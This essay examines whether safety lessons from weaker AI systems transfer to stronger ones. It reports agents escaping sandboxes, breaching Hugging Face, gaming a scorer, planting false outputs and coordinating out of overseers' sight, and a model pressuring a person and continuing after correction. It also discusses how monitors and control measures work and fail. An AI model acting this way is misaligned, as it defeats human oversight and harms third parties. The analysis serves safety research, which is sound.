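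Work on emergent misalignment gives a rough idea of the pace of research. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. By April 2026, researchers knew that common remedies could hide it, and by July they had prevented it in an experiment by controlling a model's internal activity. That is quick progress for any science. But OpenAI released GPT-4o, which many of these experiments used, in May 2024 and was rolling out GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. Pachocki says progress on alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence. Understanding of particular models is clearly growing, but much of the detailed knowledge is about models that companies have since replaced.

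## Do safety lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones?

Companies replace their models every few months, so most of what researchers learn from one model is useful only if it also applies to the next. Failures in early systems make later ones safer only if four conditions hold. The failures have to appear while systems are too weak to do serious harm. Somebody has to notice them and act. People have to be able to recover from the damage. And what they learn has to be true of the next system too.

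The builders' plan needs all four. If each has an 80 per cent chance, independently of the others, the chance of getting all four is 41 per cent. Gradual progress makes early failures and recovery more likely, because a slightly stronger system will usually do only slightly more damage. It doesn't help much with noticing or understanding a failure.

### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Developers look for early failures by testing a model before release. Suppose a system passes all of 10,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0003, so the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent.

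Suppose 5 per cent of the situations the system later meets are of a kind nobody tested, and it fails in 20 per cent of those. Its overall failure rate is about 1 per cent (0.05 × 0.2), more than thirty times the bound.

The testers calculated correctly, but they established only that the system very rarely fails in situations like the ones they tested. They learned nothing about the other 5 per cent. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help. A million tests without a failure would lower the bound to 0.0003 per cent, but the real rate would still be about 1 per cent.

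If people know where to look, ten tests of the new kind would reveal this failure 89 per cent of the time. People who don't know where to look can try the system on real work, where there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300 tasks. This is a good argument for releasing a system to a few people first, because a few hundred monitored uses can find what 10,000 tests missed. But the argument assumes that the new situations are already occurring. If they occur only once a system has much more power, as in Yudkowsky's example of the AI that makes people smile, a trial of a weaker system won't include them either.

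Some failures are also so rare that a test of ordinary size would probably miss them. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked into other organisations. If each incident was a single run, a random batch of 10,000 runs would contain none of the three about 81 per cent of the time.

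### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI built a model that could work by itself for very long periods, and used it to disprove a mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. The company then let some staff use the model and monitored the results. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the model misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had missed.

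OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what they can affect. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit these limits, but the new one often kept trying. In one case, staff told it to post its results from a public benchmark only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions said to post them publicly, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and told the user that it was working around a security check.

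OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from these failures. It found that doing better on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them. Each step of a long task can look acceptable when the whole sequence isn't, so OpenAI added a monitor that follows the entire sequence and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no successful serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

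OpenAI concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That seems a fair reading, because the failures appeared while few people had access, staff noticed them, and the damage was small. There is less evidence that the company learned something general, because replaying known failures mostly tests whether the safeguards can catch them again.

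In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praises the company for pausing and for its candor, but he is much less reassured. He thinks iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that they are "sitting on a time bomb" if they only patch each symptom as it appears. He finds it hard to believe that the model left its sandbox because it forgot this wasn't allowed. In his view, it put finishing the task above its instructions, and most of the new safeguards catch it doing this without making it less inclined to try. He also notes that the models seemed to be escaping mostly to report finished work, and a model that escaped for another reason might not tell anyone.

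Mowshowitz's distinction is important but hard to apply, because a patch and a cure look the same until a new situation reveals the difference. OpenAI's memory training at least targeted one possible cause. But on the day the company published its account, its staff were discovering that other agents had caused a much bigger failure.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

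Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

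Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

There had been warnings for about two months. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

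| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another | Nothing, as far as its report shows |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
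| 4–6 July | Agents overloaded an internal server, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses it knew about |
| 7–8 July | Evaluations resumed, and agents soon had a new message board and internet access | Did not detect the new activity until 19 July |

People at OpenAI therefore noticed several of the warnings but acted decisively on only one, in early July. Even then they treated it as a security problem, repairing the server without finding out why the agents kept trying to get out. Agents found another way out almost as soon as the evaluations resumed. This is a clear example of what Mowshowitz meant by patching a symptom. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it initially understood the whole incident primarily as a security issue,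 and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

The delay may also have made the model's behaviour worse. OpenAI trained the model that drove the attack while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that in some cases models got rewards after using methods their makers hadn't intended, which can reinforce the behaviour. So a model can learn from a failure that nobody notices during training.

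OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company had learned from its long-running model to watch whole sequences of actions, but it had not applied that lesson everywhere its agents worked.

An outside assessment had raised similar concerns. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considered whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. OpenAI took part in the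 assessment and received a private report.

OpenAI's account of who knew what is hard to check because Wijk and colleagues' agreement with the company excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, it also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* objected to these terms and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes. That would be a big improvement, because its investigations cover what the airline knew beforehand as well as what happened in the air.

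According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would ask what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced them. OpenAI has since done some of this, tracing the July behaviour to four patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It is now training models to recognise a broken task and stop safely, which is closer to addressing a cause of the behaviour than repairing a server is.

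Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, still thinks OpenAI wrongly sees the problem as mostly ordinary engineering. He complains that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. Leaving out the employees' reasoning seems more serious, since outsiders need it to judge the decision of 27 June.

Other companies were slow to find or disclose their own failures. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Other developers couldn't learn from the case until then. Meta and Anthropic had similar incidents, also during cybersecurity testing.

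### Recoverable failures and the single attempt

Hugging Face recovered, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. But OpenAI did not stop the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI noticed anything. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended then. If those runs had continued, the damage could have been greater.

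It also helped that, according to Greenblatt, the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did look for ways to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false outputs that agents had planted. The planted outputs that the investigators found were small tests and easy to notice.

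None of the incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* involved agents effectively disabling monitors or erasing evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is fairly reassuring, but it won't remain true if agents get good at the kind of tampering they tried in July. Failures would then be harder to detect and to recover from.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about the first critical attempt concerns a failure that leaves nobody able to fix anything. The July incident was not such a failure. Builders can reasonably take it as a sign that bad failures will come before catastrophic ones. Theorists can reply that people recovered because the agents still lacked certain abilities, so the incident is weak evidence about agents that have them. A lesson about agents that stop when their runs end may not apply to agents that can arrange to keep running.

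METR's work on rogue deployments suggests a way to make this dispute more precise. Evaluators can estimate how hard it would be to find and shut down a group of rogue agents, rather than whether a failure is survivable in general, and repeat the estimate for each generation of models. If the difficulty rises slowly, developers may be able to see in advance when such a failure would become irreversible. The estimates would still be uncertain, and someone would have to be willing to stop development because of them.

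The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts there will be a single moment of this kind. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025), he expects people to recognise AGI only in retrospect, much as economists declare recessions after they have started. He also argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, and compares it to Kim Jong Un, a badly "misaligned" person with an estimated arsenal of more than 50 nuclear bombs. But other countries can deter Kim because together they are far stronger than he is, so the comparison works only if people, or AI systems on their side, stay stronger than the superintelligence.

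Barak acknowledges that learning from accidents takes time. Commercial flying now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but the death rate per kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold, or about 9 per cent a year. He thinks AI could go through the equivalent of the change from bicycles to spaceships in a decade, which would leave much less time for each accident to improve the next design.

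### What has carried over to stronger models

Barak expects future AGI to be largely a scaled-up version of current models. If so, much of what people learn now will still be relevant, and developers can test safety methods on the models they have. He also concludes that a method that shows no sign of working on current models probably won't work on later ones.

Findings about how AI systems fail have carried over quite well to stronger systems. About a decade ago, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also pursued a score rather than the result their makers wanted. Newer models also still show conditional misalignment, and small input changes can still fool them.

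Developers can use this kind of knowledge to decide what to look for, but not to predict what form it will take. Someone who had studied the boat game could have predicted that later systems would cheat, but probably not that hundreds of agents would divide the work of cheating among themselves. OpenAI believes that the agents began communicating without authorisation because they generalised from being trained to work together. The boat-racing AI never had that training.

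Safety methods have a more mixed record. Sandboxes appeared to work on earlier OpenAI models partly because those models gave up, so their success was weaker evidence of the sandboxes' strength than it seemed. It didn't carry over to a model that kept trying. Pachocki reports that monitoring of written reasoning is also becoming less reliable.

The safeguards OpenAI uses in its products did better. After the July incident, the company repeated the cybersecurity evaluation with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions, and found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. This is encouraging because developers can keep such measures when they change models. But the measures don't guarantee safety when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, since a hundredth of 700 is still seven, and in July a few agents were enough to recruit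 many more.

The best evidence that a lesson from July helped later comes from September. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes two tests of the company's expanded monitoring. In one, a replay of the July activity, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had used what it learned from that incident to improve its monitors, so the monitors ought to do well on a replay of it.

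The second test was a real event in September, when a model in training reached the live internet without permission. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken more than a week to detect its agents' activity. Detection had improved, but OpenAI still did not prevent the model from getting out. The failure was also of the same broad kind as July's, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not be.

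It is less clear whether good behaviour carries over from one model to the next. Anthropic disclosed in October that, during a test, its model Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a person into approving malware. It kept going after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions. Pachocki made a similar claim for GPT-6 Astra on 6 September, but about three weeks later OpenAI delayed its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over unauthorised behaviour. Whatever made GPT-6 Astra better aligned was apparently not enough to make a more capable version safe to release.

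OpenAI now seems to assume that alignment may not carry over to stronger models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. OpenAI believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It also has its strongest models continually try to break out of its training systems, so the test should get harder as the models improve. This works only if the models try their best and report every weakness they find, and a model with a reason to hide one might not.

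Developers could test for transfer more directly by freezing a monitor built for one generation of models and measuring how much of the next generation's misbehaviour it catches. They would also need an independent way to find the misbehaviour it missed, because a drop in detections could mean either that the monitor had stopped working or that the new models misbehaved less.

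## How each expectation decides which problems get attention

People who expect safety lessons from current systems to carry over to stronger ones have a good reason to work on current systems, while people who expect those lessons to fail have to do something else, such as developing theory or persuading people to slow down. The table shows what each expectation favours on its own.

| Kind of work | If weak systems give useful warnings | If the dangerous stage comes as a surprise |
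|---|---|---|
| Theory in advance | Can mostly wait until there are systems to test it on | Urgent, because there will be no time for it later |
| Work on current models | The main source of safety methods | Useful only if something carries over |
| Preventing misuse | Important with every release | Less important than preventing the AI's own misbehaviour |
| Monitoring and evaluation | Finds the failures that people learn from | May give a last warning, or false reassurance |
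| Social adaptation | Worthwhile, since institutions have time to respond | Probably too slow |
| Slowing development | Needed only when tests turn up something bad | Buys time for theory |

Few people fall entirely on one side. Steinhardt, for instance, takes thought experiments seriously but relies mostly on data. Researchers and companies also have to consider how much time is left, what other people are working on and what their competitors will do, and these can matter as much as whether they expect a jump.

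### MIRI's agenda of 2014

MIRI set out its programme of theory in December 2014. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (MIRI, 2014) lists six supporting papers on subjects such as decision theory and how an AI could learn what to value. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made few assumptions about how people would build AGI and looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. MIRI explains on the agenda's web page that it concentrated on formal theory because people knew so little about the design of such systems.

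Soares and Fallenstein chose problems by four criteria. Researchers had to be able to make progress immediately. The subject could not already be crowded, which ruled out program verification even though Soares and Fallenstein considered it crucial. The work had to help make AI aligned, not only intelligent. Finally, it had to be work that people could not safely hand over to an AI. If an AI has reasons to deceive its makers, they can't trust it to design one that doesn't.

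Soares and Fallenstein explained the value of theory with the history of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, searching the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could search all of it, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence. They accepted that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them, but thought this was too dangerous for superintelligence.

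One problem researchers worked on was corrigibility, or how to design an agent that lets people correct it. If an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone presses its off switch, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If its designers offer it 11 points for shutting down, it will press the switch itself. If they offer exactly 10, it has no reason to interfere, but also no reason to keep the switch working. In 2014, researchers had only a partial solution.

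Researchers can study this problem without an advanced AI, and it affects any agent that tries to maximise a score. It is less clear how the answer would apply to a language model, whose designers never write down a complete list of what it values. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that their work might be irrelevant, but thought that failing to prepare was a bigger risk.

A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong post about the paper, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The commenter thought safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Karnofsky had said something similar about laboratories a year earlier.

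The agenda did allow for something like today's AI. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence for reasons nobody could quite explain. They thought it unlikely that people could align such systems, so they were trying to develop an alternative.

### Problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, started from the machine learning of the time. Steinhardt was a co-author, so two of Yudkowsky's critics from the 2013 meeting were now proposing an agenda of their own. They assumed that developers would use more reinforcement learning and would build more complex and autonomous agents. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

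1. It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
2. It gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
3. It can't ask people about every object, so it has to work out that a stray sweet wrapper is rubbish and a stray phone isn't.
4. It experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
5. It learns habits in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor.

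Researchers could start experimenting on all of these problems right away. They could, for example, train a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings, give it noisy or accented speech, and test whether its confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong. Amodei and colleagues thought that arguing about extreme scenarios led to needless speculation. They expected practical experiments to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

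Concrete problems can still be hard. One idea for preventing side effects was to penalise an agent for having too much influence, using a standard measure of how precisely it can control its surroundings. But an agent with a button that cuts off power to a million homes can only press it or not, so its measured influence from the button is just one bit. If someone nearby writes down everything the agent does, its measured influence is the maximum possible. The penalty would therefore strongly discourage note-taking but do little to discourage a blackout.

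The agendas overlapped more than their styles suggest. The robot's fifth problem is context change under another name. Soares and Fallenstein had also asked how to make an agent avoid large side effects, and they gave a real example of a system finding an unintended solution. In 2002, an evolutionary program that was supposed to make an oscillator instead turned part of a circuit board into a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. MIRI acknowledged a fair amount of overlap, and in *New paper* (2016) it announced that it would split its time about equally between a new agenda for machine learning systems and the older one.

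### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

Christiano, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, made a more general case that November for starting from existing methods. He called AGI "prosaic" if people could build it without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent, and thought that was enough to make prosaic AGI the largest focus of alignment research.

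If AGI is prosaic, researchers already know roughly what it will look like, so they have little excuse to wait. Christiano argued that not knowing the details is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Suppose there are four equally likely designs, and each would need completely different safety work. A researcher who picks one now has a one in four chance of being right, so knowing the right design beforehand would make the work at most four times as productive.

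He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, and AI that arrived early was more likely to be prosaic. Suppose you think the chance of it arriving that soon is only 20 per cent. Multiplying each probability by the value of the work gives 2 for early AI (0.2 × 10) and 0.8 for late AI (0.8 × 1), so the early case should still get about 70 per cent of your attention.

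Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. If someone did show that aligning a prosaic AGI was infeasible, AI developers would have a much stronger reason to change course or coordinate, so research on the problem would be valuable even if it failed to find a solution.

He agreed with builders about how AGI might come about but didn't want to put off the hard problems until it did, so his position doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table. "More than 10 per cent" now looks modest, given how far companies have since got by scaling up existing methods.

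### Open Philanthropy's assessment in 2017

Funders had to decide how much of each kind of research to pay for. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that grew out of GiveWell, had already supported MIRI but had strong reservations about its research. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, published his assessment of the most theoretical part of the 2014 agenda.

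Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this work, but had not found one that both persuaded its staff and captured MIRI's views. Dewey instead made the simpler argument that if people don't understand how an advanced AI should reason, they will make mistakes in designing it, and that even minor mistakes could be catastrophic because people may be unable to correct the AI once it is powerful.

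Dewey agreed that this was a serious worry, but he doubted that MIRI's theory would apply to the first advanced systems. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms about reasoning to fix or design a real AI. He estimated that if researchers completed the theory and did little other alignment work, there was a 20 per cent chance it would significantly help people build aligned AI. He lowered this to 10 per cent because he expected other methods, especially training AI on human examples and feedback, to solve much of the problem.

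Soares replied that MIRI was worried about early design decisions that later become very hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character rather than record its length. That small choice was still causing security flaws decades later. But Soares also wrote that an AGI design with a serious flaw would most likely not work at all. Steinhardt had said much the same to Yudkowsky in 2013. By this point, the disagreement was mostly about how to prepare for the less likely cases in which a flawed system does work.

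Dewey still wanted someone to fund the theory. Few other funders or researchers would support it, and MIRI could readily use more money, so even a 10 per cent chance of success made some support worthwhile. He was ambivalent about helping MIRI expand. That October, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

### Dividing an imaginary budget

Dewey's reasoning shows why you can't work out someone's priorities just from how they expect AI to develop. Suppose that a given amount of money spent on experiments with current models is worth 10 if progress is gradual, but only 1 after a jump. The same amount spent on theory is worth 2 if progress is gradual and 6 after a jump. (I.e. theory is never useless, and neither are experiments.) If *p* is the chance that progress is gradual, the expected values are:

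- experiments: 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*
- theory: 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 4*p*

These are equal when *p* is 5/13, or about 38 per cent. Above that, experiments are the better choice.

Now suppose that experiments already get ten times as much money as theory, and that the value of an extra pound falls in proportion to the money already there. An extra pound for experiments is then worth a tenth as much as before. Someone certain of gradual progress would value an extra pound at 1 for experiments and 2 for theory. Someone certain of a jump would value it at 0.1 and 6. Both should give the next pound to theory, despite their opposite expectations.

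They would still want different overall budgets. On the same assumptions, the best split funds each kind of work in proportion to its expected value. Someone 90 per cent sure of gradual progress would spend about 79 per cent of the whole budget on experiments, while someone 10 per cent sure would spend about 25 per cent.

The result also depends on how useful theory is. Someone who thinks, like Dewey, that it has about a one in ten chance of helping might divide both of its values by ten, which returns the threshold to 38 per cent even with the unequal funding. So two funders who agree about takeoff can reasonably disagree about whether to pay for agent foundations.

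### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI eventually gave up on finishing the theory in time. From 2017 it put most of its effort into new research that involved more engineering, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that this research had "largely failed". In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted them to create an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous projects later. Bourgon thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make enough progress in time, but politicians and the public had taken the risk more seriously in 2023 than MIRI had expected.

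MIRI still expected people to be unprepared for the dangerous stage, but it now thought they had much less time. The 2014 agenda was for AI that might be decades away. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Working on theory makes sense if you expect a surprise and have decades, but with only a few years, trying to get more time may be more useful.

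One person at MIRI dissented in a note, arguing that the institute was better at research than at public campaigning, and that strong technical arguments might influence regulators and AI companies more than a campaign would. A commenter on the announcement feared that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical work. Putting them off would be harmful even if MIRI is right about the risk, since a pause is more useful if researchers are ready to use it.

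### OpenAI's change of view

OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from a different expectation. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it used to expect a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI gives this as its reason for initially holding back its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

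OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI may still test it in a secure setting, give it only to trusted users, or release tools the model has made instead of the model. In September 2026, for example, it limited GPT-6 Astra's full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

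The change of view was less sudden than it sounds. In 2023, OpenAI had already called the first AGI a point on a continuum and said it preferred a gradual transition. It also warned that AI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. The 2025 statement omits both warnings, although they are compatible with continuous progress.

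Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the company's account of GPT-2. He argued that its gradual release was already an example of iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. The release schedule supports his argument, since OpenAI released four versions over nine months in 2019, from the smallest to the largest, which gave it time to see how people used each one.

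Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, defends the decision for a similar reason. Nobody knew what GPT-2 would do, and OpenAI could not take back the full model after publishing it. The feared misuse didn't happen, but OpenAI learned this while it could still decide against a full release. If Brundage and Mowshowitz are right, the GPT-2 decision doesn't illustrate the difference between the two expectations, because someone who expects gradual progress can still want to be careful with an irreversible release.

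Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, provided developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He also notes that releasing ChatGPT had effects that have little to do with whether progress is continuous. The release greatly increased spending on language models across the industry, brought OpenAI a great deal of money and helped turn it into a product company. Even if a company learns something useful from releasing a model, the release may leave everyone with less time to apply it.

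MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which one person wrote without claiming to speak for the whole institute, points out that continuous progress may be predictable without being slow. Being able to predict a change doesn't make it manageable, and OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years.

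The reply is less fair when it suggests that OpenAI accepts only evidence from building and releasing AI. OpenAI wrote that it learns from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", which leaves room for theory. The reply has a stronger argument about OpenAI's hope that more capable AI will help solve alignment. Nobody knows how capable an AI has to be to do that, or how capable it has to be to cause a global catastrophe. If causing a catastrophe takes less capability, the help comes too late. OpenAI concedes that its hope is "not yet proven".

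OpenAI earns money by releasing models, and The Decoder remarks that the new view suits the company's commercial strategy. The view could still be right, and the smooth rise in Epoch's index since 2023 is some evidence for it. But OpenAI might well have wanted to release its models whichever view it held.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind defined its expectation more carefully. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that gradual increases in computing power and research effort won't produce large jumps in general capability. They make no assumption about how quickly those inputs will grow, and they consider runaway recursive self-improvement plausible.

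Suppose a developer expects ten small steps between today's systems and a dangerous one. If each step takes a year, the developer has a year to study each new system. If AI speeds up research so much that all ten steps happen in one year, the developer has about five weeks for each. Progress is equally continuous in both cases, but in the second, people may not learn much from one system before the next arrives.

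Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly exist by 2030, so they want methods that developers can apply at short notice to the machine learning they already use. They leave out foundational research that might take many years, though they accept that it could bring greater safety benefits. They also plan only for the next several increases in scale and put off risks specific to superintelligence. This is a sensible way to divide the work if somebody else is doing the foundational research, but it is riskier if every developer reasons the same way.

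They concentrate on misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, a developer tests whether a model has dangerous abilities and, if it does, restricts access and protects the model from theft. To prevent harm from misalignment, developers try to train a model that doesn't pursue bad goals. They then treat the model as untrustworthy anyway, monitoring it and limiting what it can reach, which gives them some protection even if their training methods fail.

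Shah and colleagues also expect AI to take on more of the safety work if progress speeds up. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems because they thought people couldn't safely delegate them to AI. This disagreement may matter more than the one about jumps. Faster AI progress also speeds up safety progress if people can reliably check an AI's safety research, but otherwise an AI with bad goals could be helping to design its own safeguards.

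In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic organised its priorities around a range of scenarios for how hard alignment will turn out to be. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are largely sufficient, and misuse and social disruption are the bigger worries. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but researchers can prevent it with a great deal of work. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence of this and persuade the world not to build it.

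This plan depends less on guessing the future correctly, since Anthropic can change its priorities as it learns which scenario it is in. But a model that hides its goals would make a pessimistic scenario look like an optimistic one, so the plan relies heavily on interpretability and on tests that can detect deception.

### Harms that neither expectation puts first

All these agendas leave some problems for other people. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote only about accidents, and listed privacy, fairness, deliberate abuse and economic effects as related subjects. Shah and colleagues set aside what they call structural risks, which come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems. They explain that these risks often require new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't easily provide.

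Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that such boundaries themselves do harm by influencing which researchers work together, whom funders support and whom politicians consult. They would count any research project that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety, including work on biased algorithms and surveillance, and judge each project on its merits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) makes a related criticism. It compares three of the five problems from 2016 with real cases and looks for difficulties that a purely technical classification misses.

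A broader definition would probably improve advice to governments, which have to deal with all of these harms. But it doesn't settle how to compare a biased hiring system that is hurting people now with a small chance of human extinction. People still have to estimate how likely extinction is and whether anything they do now will make it less likely, and those estimates depend on how they expect AI to develop. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would rank social adaptation near the top, while someone who expects a hard takeoff would rank it near the bottom.

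### Slowing down in 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to slow some of their own work because of what their models had done. OpenAI announced on 18 August that, after the Hugging Face attack, it had paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, it reported that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

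According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, in late September, announced a wider pause on all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

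OpenAI's 2025 statement was mostly about what to release, but a year later the company was deciding whether it could safely continue training. Its pauses fit the builders' plan fairly well, since people saw a failure, stopped and tried to fix the cause. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a danger it had not yet seen. A pause of a few weeks is also far too short to develop the kind of theory MIRI wanted in 2014.

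Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He had criticised Yudkowsky in 2013, but was now recommending something closer to the theorists' remedy. He came to want more time after watching AI speed up research at his own company, without expecting a sudden jump.

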